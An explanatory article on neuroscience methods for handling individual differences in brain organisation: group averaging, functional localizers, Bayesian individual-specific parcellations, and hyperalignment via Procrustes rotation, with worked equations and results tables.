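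The scoring method can only find patterns that resemble its templates, so the team also used a standard measure of how smoothly a map varies from place to place. Regions with high chain scores tended to have less smooth maps, but the correlation between the two measures was only about −0.3. This is weaker support than the paper implies by calling the results "almost identical". The agreement between datasets is also about where chains tend to be common, and does not mean that a given patch is in the same place in different people.

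Researchers could use the same order with trained networks. They could test every head in each of the nine seeds of Pythia-14M for the behavior of Trott's noun phrase heads, then report the share of seeds that have such a head, instead of averaging the activity of the same-numbered head across seeds.

Unlike averaging, measuring individuals first requires enough data on each one for the measurement to be meaningful. It also requires a criterion for what counts as the same across individuals, as Trott's work does for networks. Gordon and colleagues, in their midnight study, and Ladwig and colleagues both named each person's brain networks by comparing them with templates, and Ladwig and colleagues' templates came from a group map.

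### Where averages work well

In an article from the Beckman Institute in Illinois, where he works, Zach Ladwig compares averaging brains to averaging photographs of ten faces. The eyes and mouth come out clearly because they are in similar places on everyone, while eyebrows and hairlines blur. The brain's visual, motor and auditory systems are more like the eyes, because their networks vary in position much less than those in the prefrontal cortex. An average is therefore a better guide to these systems than to the prefrontal cortex, though the blurred maps of foot, hand and tongue movement show that it can still lose detail.

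Averages also capture the broad layout of the association networks. All ten people in the Midnight Scan Club had the main regions of the default and frontoparietal networks in the expected parts of the cortex. Braga and Buckner found that individuals' networks mostly fell inside the borders of Yeo and colleagues' seven-network map. Their finer maps split the group networks into parts without contradicting the overall scheme. In *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, Gratton and colleagues (2018) found that variation in functional networks depended most on features common to the group and stable features of each individual. The task a person was doing had a modest influence, and the day of the scan had very little.

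Averaging over a large group greatly reduces noise. If each person's measurement has independent random error of size $\sigma$, the error in an average of $n$ people is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging 1,000 people makes it about 32 times smaller. Differences between people in where a brain region sits do not shrink this way, so adding more people gives a more precise picture of the blurred pattern.

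Even so, some fine detail can survive in group data. The UK Biobank, a very large health study, collected only one six-minute resting scan per person. Braga and colleagues looked through its published network maps, which combine data from 4,181 people, and found two that resembled networks A and B. They recognized the pair because they had already seen both networks in individual brains.

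## How is the map of one particular brain made?

To measure each brain before averaging the results, researchers have to find the same region or network in each person, wherever it lies. They mainly use functional localizers or individual-specific parcellations. A functional localizer is a short test that identifies a region in each person by its responses. An individual-specific parcellation labels the regions or networks across a person's whole cortex, usually from scans taken at rest.

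### Finding a region by its responses

Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare brain regions to the Gulf Stream. The place where this current leaves the American coast can shift by as much as 100 kilometers, so oceanographers first find the current, for example by measuring water temperature, and then take their samples. Researchers who use a localizer likewise find a region in each person before they study it. A typical language localizer has four steps:

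1. A person in the scanner reads sentences and, for comparison, strings of nonwords. At each voxel, the researcher subtracts the response to nonwords from the response to sentences. This difference is the contrast.
2. The researcher limits the search to a few parts of the brain. In the procedure described in EvLab's *FAQ* (EvLab is a language laboratory at MIT), these search areas come from a group map of where earlier participants' responses overlapped.
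3. Within each search area, the researcher selects this person's most responsive voxels, such as the top 10%.
4. The researcher measures how the selected voxels respond in scans that played no part in the selection.

The group map only limits where researchers search, so a region can be anywhere within those limits. Because the rest of the procedure depends on responses, researchers have also been able to try localizers on language models.

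The last step matters because the top 10% of voxels always exist, even in a search area that has nothing to do with language. Let $c_v$ be the true contrast at voxel $v$, and let $e_v$ and $e'_v$ be the random errors in two separate sets of scans. The researcher observes

$$\hat{c}_v = c_v + e_v \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{c}'_v = c_v + e'_v$$

Choosing the voxels with the highest $\hat{c}_v$ favors those with large positive errors. If the true contrast is zero everywhere and the errors follow a bell curve, the top tenth of voxels will average about 1.75 standard deviations above zero in the first set of scans, but the same voxels will average about zero in the second. Saxe and colleagues use the term "voxel-sniffing" for finding a voxel and demonstrating its response with the same data.

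Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko (2012), in *Subject-specific functional localizers increase sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses*, compared localizers with traditional group analyses, using the same total amount of data for each. Localizers were usually better at detecting real responses and at distinguishing neighboring areas with different functions. Traditional group analyses gained very little from cleaner scans, as one would expect if misalignment between people is the main problem. Researchers can also apply the localizer method to old data without a dedicated localizer, provided each person did several runs.

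Language regions illustrate the second advantage. According to EvLab, voxels that a person's own localizer scan identifies as language-selective do not respond at all to a spatial memory task. The difference between their responses to sentences and to nonwords is also several times larger than in regions taken from a group map. Group regions can mix the two functions, as in Ladwig and colleagues' prefrontal data.

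Localizers can also reveal small effects. Saxe and colleagues describe a region that responds to pictures of bodies, and slightly more to body parts seen from another person's viewpoint than from one's own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people did not detect this preference, but it was statistically significant when the researchers first located the region in each person. A laboratory in Wales and one in the United States both found the preference, using different pictures and scanners.

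A localizer is only useful if it selects roughly the same voxels each time. Saxe and colleagues cite evidence that the regions localizers find are very consistent in position between scans. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, were more cautious. They scanned 45 people twice with localizers for words and objects, and found that the selected voxels overlapped most when the threshold for counting a voxel as active was least selective. When the selected voxels shift between scans, the main experiment partly measures the wrong tissue, which weakens and biases its results.

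Surgeons need reliable maps to avoid damaging language regions. In *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI*, Van Kube, Thomas and colleagues (2025) adapted a language task into German for planning operations and tested it in 24 healthy volunteers on two different days. They wanted an alternative to the arbitrary thresholds common in clinics, and found that individually defined regions were more reliable.

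### Does a localizer assume what it is supposed to find?

In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued that separate localizer scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of the brain. Saxe and colleagues replied in the same journal. Friston and Henson (2006) responded in *Commentary on*, where they called the localizer method tautological. In their view, it can only tell researchers about "the functional selectivity of functionally selective voxels".

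The charge of circularity is too strong, because a localizer ensures that the selected voxels respond to the localizing contrast but doesn't determine how they respond to anything else. For example, Epstein and Kanwisher found a region that responded much more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. They then showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms without furniture, and the furniture rearranged at random. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, which suggested that it responds to spatial layout and not to the number of objects. The selection of voxels did not guarantee this result. In other studies, regions found with localizers responded to so many tasks that the researchers argued against treating them as having a single function.

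Friston and Henson have a better case when they object that testing one region cannot establish that a response is specific to it, because the same response may occur in places the researcher never examined. Saxe and colleagues agree, and recommend using several localizers together or adding a whole-brain analysis. EvLab does both. Friston and Henson answer that a whole-brain analysis makes the localizer redundant. Saxe and colleagues claim that testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels gives greater statistical power, but researchers can get the same benefit by restricting a whole-brain analysis to the voxels in those regions.

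Another objection is that localizers could make claims about populations misleading by hiding degeneracy, in which different mechanisms produce the same behavior. If some people use one region for a task and others use a different one, researchers using a localizer could give both regions the same name, and the pooled result would hide the difference. Researchers can reduce this risk by using small search areas and reporting where each person's region was. But if two regions with different roles lie inside the same search area, a shared response to one contrast will not reveal the difference.

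Much of the remaining dispute is about experimental design. Friston and his colleagues prefer to build the localizer into the main experiment. For instance, a researcher could show faces and objects during both an easy and a hard task. The researcher would select the voxels that respond more to faces than to objects, then compare the hard task with the easy one in those voxels. In a balanced design, the two comparisons are statistically independent, so the selection does not bias the test. The researcher can also check whether the preference for faces changes with the task, which a separate localizer scan cannot show.

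However, the data used to select the region would still exaggerate the preference for faces itself. Friston and Henson respond that nobody would test the effect they had used to select the region. But researchers sometimes need an unbiased measure of that effect for comparison, as Epstein and Kanwisher did when they tested empty rooms against furnished ones. A separate localizer makes sense in such cases, while a combined design is better for studying how a response depends on context.

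The two sides also disagree about averaging the signal over all the voxels in a region. Friston and Henson point out that the average describes the region properly only if its voxels respond alike. Saxe and colleagues treat whether they respond alike as something to test. In the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, the pattern of activity across voxels distinguished faces from other things but not bottles from shoes.

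Neither side disputed that regions vary in position from brain to brain, and Friston and Henson accepted that researchers can analyze each brain without warping it to a template. The two also predicted that localizer-defined regions would disappear within years. But *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (2026) describes localizers as increasingly popular, and *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (2025) presents a single test for locating many regions.

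### Labeling the whole cortex

A localizer finds only the regions it tests for. To label every point on a person's cortex, many researchers use resting scans, but a short resting scan is noisy. Kong, Li and colleagues therefore combined each person's data with knowledge about the population (*Spatial Topography of Individual-Specific Cortical Networks Predicts Human Cognition, Personality and Emotion*, 2018). They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which has several layers, each varying around the one above.

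The raw material is the connectivity profile that Yeo and colleagues used for their group atlas, which records the places most strongly correlated with a given point. The model treats each profile as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a kind of bell curve for directions, written here as $\mathrm{vMF}$. The distribution has a central direction and a concentration, and a high concentration means little variation. For network $l$, person $s$, session $t$ and cortical point $n$, the layers are

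$$\mu_l^{s} \sim \mathrm{vMF}(\mu_l^{g}, \epsilon_l)$$

$$\mu_l^{s,t} \sim \mathrm{vMF}(\mu_l^{s}, \sigma_l)$$

$$X_n^{s,t} \sim \mathrm{vMF}(\mu_l^{s,t}, \kappa) \quad \text{if point } n \text{ belongs to network } l$$

For the default network, for example, the top level is the group profile $\mu_l^g$, the network's typical connectivity across everyone. Each person has their own version, $\mu_l^s$, and the concentration $\epsilon_l$ controls how far these versions stray from the group profile. A person's profile also changes a little between scanning sessions, which gives $\mu_l^{s,t}$, and $\sigma_l$ controls the size of these changes. Even within a session, points in the default network differ in their connections, so each point's observed profile, $X_n^{s,t}$, varies around the session's profile, and $\kappa$ controls how much.

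Connectivity may change between sessions, but the model assumes that each point keeps the same network label. It chooses the label using three kinds of evidence. In simplified form, the score of network $l$ at point $n$ is

$$\kappa \sum_t \mu_l^{s,t} \cdot X_n^{s,t} + \log \Theta_{l,n} - V d_n(l)$$

The first term is high when the point's connections resemble those of the network in that person. The second is the spatial prior, where $\Theta_{l,n}$ is the probability of finding network $l$ at that position, estimated from other people. The third penalizes patchiness, where $d_n(l)$ is the number of neighboring points with a different label and $V$ sets the size of the penalty.

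The labels and the profiles depend on each other, so an algorithm has to estimate them together. It starts from a group map, then alternates between updating the person's profiles using the current labels and updating the labels using the new profiles. Kong and colleagues first learn the group-level quantities from a training set of people with several sessions each. They can then map a new person without returning to the training data.

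The layers determine how much the model trusts the group. Given the session profiles, the best estimate of a person's own profile points in the direction of

$$\epsilon_l\, \mu_l^{g} + \sigma_l \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_l^{s,t}$$

where $T$ is the number of sessions. If $\epsilon_l$ and $\sigma_l$ were equal, the group would contribute half of the total weight after one session and a tenth after nine. The group has more influence when people resemble one another or when a person's sessions disagree. With plenty of consistent data, the estimate follows the individual.

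### Why a model needs several sessions

Some earlier methods allowed for variation between people but not between one person's sessions. With such a method, a researcher can mistake a temporary fluctuation for a lasting difference between people. Let $\tau^2$ be the true variance between people in some measurement and $\omega^2$ the variance between one person's sessions. If each person has $T$ sessions and the researcher averages them, the variance observed between people is

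$$\tau^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{T}$$

Suppose $\tau^2$ is 1 and $\omega^2$ is 3. With one session per person, the observed variance is 4, and three-quarters of it does not come from stable differences between people. Scanning more people would not reduce that share, but scanning each person nine times would lower the observed variance to about 1.3.

Kong and colleagues found that networks for movement and sensation varied less between people than association networks did, but more between sessions. A researcher who ignored variation between sessions would overstate individual differences most in the motor cortex. Some of this variation may reflect what people do with their eyes. A visual network was less stable in a dataset where participants simply kept their eyes open than in two others where they looked at a cross. But variation between short sessions also includes measurement error, so a person's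 networks may change less from day to day than these results suggest.

Most studies scan each person only once. For these studies, Kong and colleagues split the scan in half and treat the halves as two sessions. This cannot capture day-to-day changes, but it worked well in their tests. They made maps from one part of each person's data and measured how strongly activity at points in the same network was correlated in the rest of the data. Their maps from a single 10-minute session did as well on this test as maps that two leading methods made from 50 minutes of data.

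One of those methods, the iterative procedure of Wang and colleagues (2015), also starts from the group atlas and repeatedly adjusts the map to fit one person (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions*). The atlas has less influence where people are known to differ or where the person's signal is clear, and its influence fades with each round until the person's own data determine the map. Wang and colleagues found that the resulting maps were comparable to those made by electrically stimulating the cortex in surgical patients. Kong and colleagues' model keeps the group information throughout, which probably helps it with short scans. With equal amounts of data, its networks were about 4% more internally consistent than those from Wang and colleagues' procedure.

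In *Organization of the Human Cerebral Cortex Estimated Within Individuals*, Du, DiNicola and colleagues applied the same model to much more data per person. They developed a 15-network version using data from two people with 31 scanning sessions each, then used it on 15 new people with 8 to 11 sessions each. They also checked the networks without the model, by picking single points in the cortex and mapping where activity was correlated with theirs. During tasks, the networks responded differently to language, social reasoning and remembered scenes. These results are better evidence that the divisions are real than the model's output alone.

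### Giving patches in different brains the same name

Once everyone has a map, a researcher still has to match the patches in one brain to those in another. In Kong and colleagues' model, whole networks are already matched, because each person's version of network 5, for example, is an adjusted copy of the same group profile and keeps its label.

Matching individual patches is harder, because one network has patches in several lobes and the number varies between people. Li and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' procedure to map 677 people, then matched each person's patches to 116 regions in a group atlas. They compared patches only with regions of the same network, using three rules:

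- If a patch overlaps one atlas region by more than 20 mesh points, it takes that region's name.
- If it overlaps several, the algorithm splits it and gives each remaining point to the nearest region along the cortical surface.
- If it overlaps none, it takes the name of the nearest region, provided the distance is below a set limit. Otherwise it stays "unrecognized".

Using these rules, Li and colleagues found 92 of the 116 regions in all 677 people. The regions missing in some people were mostly small. The researchers could not tell whether those people lacked them or the method had failed to detect them.

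The rules can also get matches wrong. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere, but some do so mainly in the right. Li and colleagues point out that if someone has no language area on the left, their method will not match that person's right-hemisphere area to other people's left-hemisphere one. Similarly, if two atlas regions have merged into a single patch in someone's brain, the splitting rule will still cut it in two. Kong and colleagues saw this kind of unusual layout in some people, with two prefrontal patches of a control network joined.

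Other methods include every region in every person's map by design. Levi, Chopra and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of using group-averaged or individualized brain parcellations*, used an algorithm that adjusts the borders of a 100-region atlas to fit each person but keeps all 100 regions. This makes comparisons easy, since region 12 in one person always has a counterpart in another. But researchers cannot use such maps to estimate how common a region is, because every map includes it. Similarly, Kong and colleagues found all 17 networks in every individual map, but their model was set up to find those 17 and used the group's layout as a guide.

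A prior helps most when a person's data are poor, but that is also when it is most likely to make an unusual brain look ordinary. With longer scans, the person's data can outweigh the prior. Priors from healthy adults need particular care in patients, whose brains may be organized differently.

### How well the maps capture the person

An individual map should change little when researchers scan the same person again. Kong and colleagues made two maps of each of several hundred people from separate scans. On average, two maps of the same person overlapped by 77.9%, and maps of different people by 65.4%. In a smaller group with more scanning time, the figures were 81.6% and 59.4%. The maps contain stable information about individuals, but even the same person's two maps disagreed considerably. The gap between same-person and different-person similarity was much wider in Ladwig and colleagues'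 longer scans of the lateral prefrontal cortex.

Connectivity can also identify people. Finn and colleagues (2015) took a person's pattern of connections from one day and searched for the most similar pattern in a set from another day. With resting scans, they picked the right person out of 126 more than nine times in ten. The patterns are therefore distinctive, but the study doesn't show why. Finn and colleagues measured connections between regions in a group atlas, so differences in where each person's own regions lie could have contributed. In Li and colleagues' data, connectivity tended to vary more between people in the parts of the cortex where the positions of regions also varied more, with a correlation of 0.49.

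Gratton and colleagues scanned each of nine people many times and measured how much more alike two scans were when they came from the same person, the same task or the same day. They found that the day of a scan has very little influence. This is compatible with the large session effects in short scans, because scanning each person many times reduced the measurement error. The result also suggests that long enough scans on a few days can describe a person's networks reasonably well.

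Individual maps can look very different from the atlas they started from. When Levi and colleagues adjusted their 100-region atlas to each of 121 people with early psychosis and 57 healthy people, about 43% of cortical points moved to a different region. The adjusted maps fit new scans of the healthy group only slightly better than the atlas did, raising the average correlation between points in the same region from 0.364 to 0.372. Many of the points that moved probably lay near borders, where either label fits about equally well, and some must have moved because of noise, so 43% is not the share of the cortex that the atlas got wrong.

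Task data are another reason for caution. Kong and colleagues checked how evenly each network responded during seven kinds of task. Their individual maps did only 0.63% better than the group atlas, which matched or beat two of the other individual mapping methods. Li and colleagues found more benefit when they averaged task responses within matched regions. People's activation patterns were more alike than with atlas regions, and groups of 20 to 50 people were enough to detect more of the regions that were active in the full sample.

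The choice of map can also change conclusions about illness. Levi and colleagues compared connections in patients and healthy people using both the group atlas and individual maps. They found differences in 2,877 of 3,570 connections with the group atlas and 2,672 with the individual maps. At the strictest of their three thresholds, the gap was much larger, with 1,257 against 775. Some apparent differences in connectivity may therefore come from regions being in different places. However, when the team grouped the connections into large networks, the two methods gave similar results.

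Kong and colleagues also tried to predict behavior from the maps, using data from 577 people with scores on 58 measures of cognition, personality and emotion. To predict a person's score, they averaged other people's scores, giving more weight to those whose networks overlapped most with that person's. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.08, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation between people. The best result among the main cognitive tests was for reading aloud, at 0.29, or about 8% of the variation. The method failed to predict how well people recognize emotions. The positions of networks predicted behavior better than their sizes did.

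Li and colleagues did better with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Connections between individual regions gave a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the same regions in the group atlas. But the group approach matched this 0.30 when the team used Glasser and colleagues' finer atlas and aligned the brains by function as well as by folds. Adding each region's size and position from the individual maps raised the correlation to 0.35. Alignment removes such differences to make brains comparable, but some of them are apparently related to how people think.

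## How does hyperalignment put different brains into one space?

Individual maps account for differences in where regions sit, but brains also differ inside those regions. Two people may both have a face-selective region of typical size and location, yet a dog's face will produce a different pattern across its voxels in each person. If researchers train a computer to recognize such patterns in one brain, they usually have to retrain it for the next. Hyperalignment addresses this problem by having people watch the same film in the scanner, so that each moment gives one pattern of activity in every brain. An algorithm then transforms each brain's data until the patterns for the same moment match.

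### One rotation per brain

If a region had only two voxels, its response to a picture would be a pair of numbers, which we could plot as a point on a plane. With 500 voxels, the response is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the responses over the course of a film trace a path through that space. Hyperalignment assumes that two people's paths have nearly the same shape. The paths point in different directions because each person's axes are their own voxels, and voxel 12 in one brain has no special connection with voxel 12 in another. If the assumption is right, rotating one path will make it closely match the other.

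Let $X$ hold the first brain's data, with a row for each moment of the film and a column for each voxel, and let $Y$ hold the second brain's data in the same form. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix $R$ that solves

$$\min_{R}\ \lVert XR - Y \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top}R = I$$

The quantity to minimize is the sum of squared differences between matching entries. The condition on $R$ allows only rotations and reflections, which turn or flip the whole set of points without changing the distances between them.

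A rotation does not change the size of $X$, so expanding the square gives

$$\lVert XR - Y \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^{\top}X^{\top}Y)$$

Only the last term depends on $R$, and we want it to be as large as possible. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation. The last term is largest when $R$ cancels the two rotations and leaves only the stretch:

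$$X^{\top}Y = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad R = UV^{\top}$$

A small example has two voxels and three stimuli. Each number is a voxel's response relative to its own average, so a negative number means a below-average response.

| | Brain 1, voxel 1 | Brain 1, voxel 2 | Brain 2, voxel 1 | Brain 2, voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| House | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shoe | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

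Brain 2 is brain 1 rotated by 90 degrees, but comparing them voxel by voxel doesn't reveal this. The correlation between the two brains is zero at both voxel 1 and voxel 2. If a researcher tries to identify what the second person saw by finding the closest pattern in brain 1, every answer is wrong, because the face pattern in brain 2 is closest to the shoe pattern in brain 1, the house to the face, and the shoe to the house.

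The Procrustes solution uses all pairs of voxels, not just those with the same number:

$$X^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ -6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros on the diagonal show that the responses of same-numbered voxels are unrelated. The 8 shows that voxel 1 in the first brain responds like voxel 2 in the second, and the −6 shows that voxel 2 in the first brain responds like voxel 1 in the second but with the opposite sign. Multiplying $X$ by $R$ turns the face pattern (2, 1) into (−1, 2), which is the second brain's face pattern, and the other two patterns also match exactly.

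Real brains never match exactly, and the best rotation usually blends many voxels instead of swapping two. A rotation also can't change the distances between patterns. In both toy brains, the face and house patterns are about 3.6 units apart. If they had been only 1 unit apart in the second brain, no rotation would have made the brains agree. Shuffling the units in a layer of a trained network is also an orthogonal transformation, so researchers can apply the same algorithm to networks.

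### Building a space for everyone

With more than two brains, the algorithm needs a common target, or template. Let $B_s$ be the data of person $s$, $R_s$ that person's rotation and $M$ the template. The goal is to minimize the total mismatch

$$\sum_{s} \lVert B_s R_s - M \rVert_F^2$$

The template and the rotations depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between updating them. Barbarant (2025) gives a formula of this kind for building templates. One step holds the template fixed and solves for each rotation, which is an ordinary Procrustes problem. The next step keeps those rotations and averages the rotated data, which gives the best template for them. Neither step can increase the total mismatch, so repeating them lowers it until it levels off. A different starting point may lead to a somewhat different result.

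Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, introduced hyperalignment with a short version of this loop:

1. They chose one brain arbitrarily as the first template. They rotated a second brain to match it and averaged the two, then rotated a third brain to match the average, and so on through the whole group.
2. They rotated every brain to match the template from the first pass, then averaged all the brains again.
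3. They rotated each brain to match this new template and kept the final rotation.

The second pass gave every brain the same weight, which reduced the influence of the arbitrary order in which the team added them. In the first pass, the team had averaged each new brain with the running template, so later brains counted for more.

Because the final rotation applies to a person's voxels rather than to the film, researchers can use it to bring any other data from those voxels into the common space, including data from experiments with different stimuli.

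### Testing the method with an action film

Haxby and colleagues scanned 21 people while they watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, recording 2,205 patterns of brain activity per person, one every three seconds. They used 500 voxels from each hemisphere of the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that is important for recognizing objects. Ten participants also looked at still pictures of faces (male, female, monkey and dog), shoes, chairs and houses. The other eleven saw pictures of six animal species.

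The team then trained classifiers on other people's patterns and tested whether the classifiers could identify what a new person was seeing. For the film, they calculated the rotations from one half and tested on the other. The classifier had to pick out an 18-second stretch from more than 1,000 alternatives. For the pictures, they calculated the rotations from the whole film.

| Test | Chance | Other people's data, anatomical alignment | Other people's data, hyperalignment | The person's own data |
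|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches of film | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| Seven kinds of face and object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, a classifier trained on other people's data did as well as one trained on the person's own data. It also made similar mistakes, such as confusing male faces with female ones. The film had no within-person test because each stretch appeared only once.

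Two details make the result a little less striking. The anatomical comparison used an older volume-based method, and a better one would probably have narrowed the gap. The classifiers trained on other people also had far more data (441 patterns for the faces and objects, compared with 49 for the within-person classifier). The equal scores therefore don't mean that another person's brain is as good a guide as one's own, and Haxby and colleagues accept that more data would improve the within-person scores.

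The common space started with 1,000 dimensions, but many were redundant. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and kept the top 35. With these 35, accuracy was 68.3% for the film, 64.8% for faces and objects, and 67.6% for animals, nearly the same as with all 1,000. Accuracy was lower with 20 or fewer.

A localizer that finds the fusiform face area measures just one direction in this space, the difference between responses to faces and objects. The team recovered that direction from the 35 dimensions, and its map in each brain fitted the borders of the person's own face area well. But according to the 2020 review by Haxby and colleagues, it accounted for only 7% of the variation in responses to the film, while the largest component accounted for 22%. A localizer can therefore find a region correctly and still miss most of how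 the surrounding cortex responds during a film.

### Why the stimuli have to be varied

Hyperalignment can only align the patterns that the stimuli produce. Haxby and colleagues tested this by calculating the rotations from the still pictures instead of the film. These rotations worked well within the same picture experiment. Accuracy was 62.9% for faces and objects and 76.2% for animals, and the animal result was better than with the film.

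These rotations worked poorly on the film. Rotations based on the faces and objects identified 17.6% of film stretches, compared with 65.8% for film-based rotations in the same ten people. In the other group, rotations based on the animal pictures identified 28.3%, compared with 74.9% for film-based rotations. Both low scores are below the 32.0% that anatomical alignment achieved across the two groups, so a rotation based on too few kinds of stimulus can apparently perform worse than anatomical alignment.

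Accuracy on the pictures hardly changed when the team removed every moment of the film in which a monkey, dog, insect or bird appeared, along with the following 30 seconds, so the film did not succeed simply because it contained the right animals. The best results required about 85 minutes of film, which is a serious problem for a laboratory whose participants each spend an hour in the scanner.

### From one region to the whole cortex

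A single rotation over the whole cortex could mix voxels at the front of the brain with voxels at the back. Guntupalli and colleagues (2016) prevented this with searchlights, small overlapping patches that together cover the cortex. According to the 2020 review by Haxby and colleagues, researchers first align the brains anatomically, then calculate a separate rotation within each searchlight and add the rotations together. Only nearby points can mix. The combined transformation is close to a rotation within any small area but not over the whole brain.

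In Guntupalli and colleagues' study, hyperalignment nearly doubled the correlation between different people's responses to a film over time. Shared information is also widespread. *An fMRI dataset in response to "The Grand Budapest Hotel"* used one part of that film to align people and another to test them. Classifiers identified 15-second stretches of the film at above-chance rates across the whole cortex. Their accuracy averaged 16.6% and reached 71.2% in the best searchlight, compared with less than 0.1% by chance.

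Searchlight hyperalignment also made the distances between patterns more alike across people. In two studies, the correlation between people's sets of distances rose by 46% to 75%. The distances can change because the searchlights overlap, which lets the algorithm bring information into a patch from just outside it and move other information out. A rotation alone would leave them unchanged. If a function lies a few millimeters further forward in one person, part of it may fall outside the patch until the algorithm moves it in.

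### Aligning brains by their connections

*A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* introduced a version of hyperalignment that aligns brains by their functional connectivity. Each row of the data matrix contains the correlations between every point in a patch of cortex and one target elsewhere in the brain, instead of the patch's responses at one moment in a film. The rest of the procedure is the same. This version works with resting scans because people do not have to see the same thing at the same time.

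The 2020 review compares the two versions on the same film data, averaged over the cortex:

| Measure | Anatomical alignment | Alignment by responses | Alignment by connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between people's connectivity profiles | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Correlation between people's distances | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Stretches of film identified | 1.0% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

The response and connectivity versions each did best on their own kind of data, but both did far better than anatomical alignment on everything. Because they start from different measurements, this is good evidence that they find a real correspondence between brains rather than a quirk of one kind of data. *Hybrid hyperalignment* (2021) combined the two in a single space. The combined version aligned responses at least as well as the response version did, and it aligned connectivity better than the connectivity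 version did.

Connectivity alignment still has to start from a rough correspondence between brains, because the targets must be comparable across people. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, for instance, used the average activity of each of the 360 regions in Glasser and colleagues' atlas as its targets. A group atlas is accurate enough here because averaging over a whole region reduces the effect of small errors at its borders.

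### Other ways to build the common space

Chen and colleagues' shared response model (2015) limits the number of dimensions from the start. In the notation above, it describes each person's data as

$$B_s = M W_s^{\top} + E_s$$

Here $M$ has only $k$ columns, each a time course that everyone shares, and the researcher chooses $k$. The matrix $W_s$ contains $k$ patterns over that person's own voxels, and $E_s$ is the part of the data that the shared time courses don't explain. Hyperalignment with full rotations keeps all of a person's data, including noise, while the shared response model discards everything outside the $k$ dimensions. Discarding data distorts the distances between patterns somewhat, but Haxby and colleagues report that it appears to filter out noise and that classification can improve substantially.

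Researchers usually compare alignment methods by how well a classifier works on people it was not trained on. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* explains why this is a better test than the correlation between people's brain activity. Any method that blurs the data can raise that correlation by making brains look more alike, but blurring is less likely to help a classifier.

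In such tests, functional methods tend to differ more from anatomical alignment than from one another. Michalke (2025) trained classifiers to tell function words, such as "the", from content words, such as "house". With anatomical alignment, accuracy on new people was 50.8%, barely above the 50% chance level. Hyperalignment reached 61.1%, and two other functional methods reached 63.7% and 63.8%. *Sample-Efficient Decoding of Visual Stimuli from fMRI Through Inter-Individual Functional Alignment* ranked candidate images and videos by how well they fitted a new person's brain activity, and functional alignment halved the median rank of the correct one.

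Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, compared several kinds of map on the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. They first compressed each person's data, then learned maps between pairs of people from up to 485 photographs that both had seen. They tested each map by using it to find the matching photograph among 515 new ones. Rotations ranked the right photograph first 88.2% of the time. Ridge regression, which allows stretching but penalizes large weights, did so 88.6% of the time, and ordinary linear regression, which has no penalty, 77.2%. Limiting a map's flexibility therefore seems to help when data are scarce, although how flexible a map should be also depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from a match.

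Some researchers replace searchlights with the regions of an atlas. Barbarant, following Bazeille and colleagues (2021), used an atlas with 400 regions and aligned each region separately. This is simpler, but the alignment can't move information across a border that may be in the wrong place for a particular person. Haxby and colleagues' review makes the same objection to aligning within fixed regions.

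### Keeping the test separate from the alignment

A close match on the data used to compute the rotations is weak evidence that two brains are alike. A rotation in 500 dimensions has 124,750 adjustable quantities. In such a large space, random patterns of similar length are nearly at right angles, so a rotation can line up one small set of them almost exactly with another. Two sets of pure noise would therefore appear to match. Treating such a match as strong evidence is the same kind of error as using the same scans to choose a localizer's voxels and measure their response.

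The remedy, testing on separate data, is also the same. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* calculated the rotations from three parts of a nature documentary and tested them on the fourth. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* took its rotations from a separate session in which people watched the second half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. Michalke also left the test person out when building the template, then rotated that person's data to match it.

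Even with a proper test, the match can be much worse on new stimuli. In *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026) fitted Procrustes alignment and the shared response model to data from 872 photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset that everyone had seen, then tested both methods on 128 others. With both methods, people's data agreed clearly less on the new photographs. Reporting only the result for the original 872 would have overstated how similar the brains were.

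### Where is a finding, once the voxels are mixed?

A dimension of the common space is a weighted mixture of voxels, so it has no single location. This matters to anyone who wants to know where in the brain something happens, such as a surgeon. Searchlights keep each mixture within a small area, but the researcher has to choose their size. Larger searchlights can accommodate bigger differences between people but give a vaguer location. According to the 2020 review, nobody had systematically studied which size is best.

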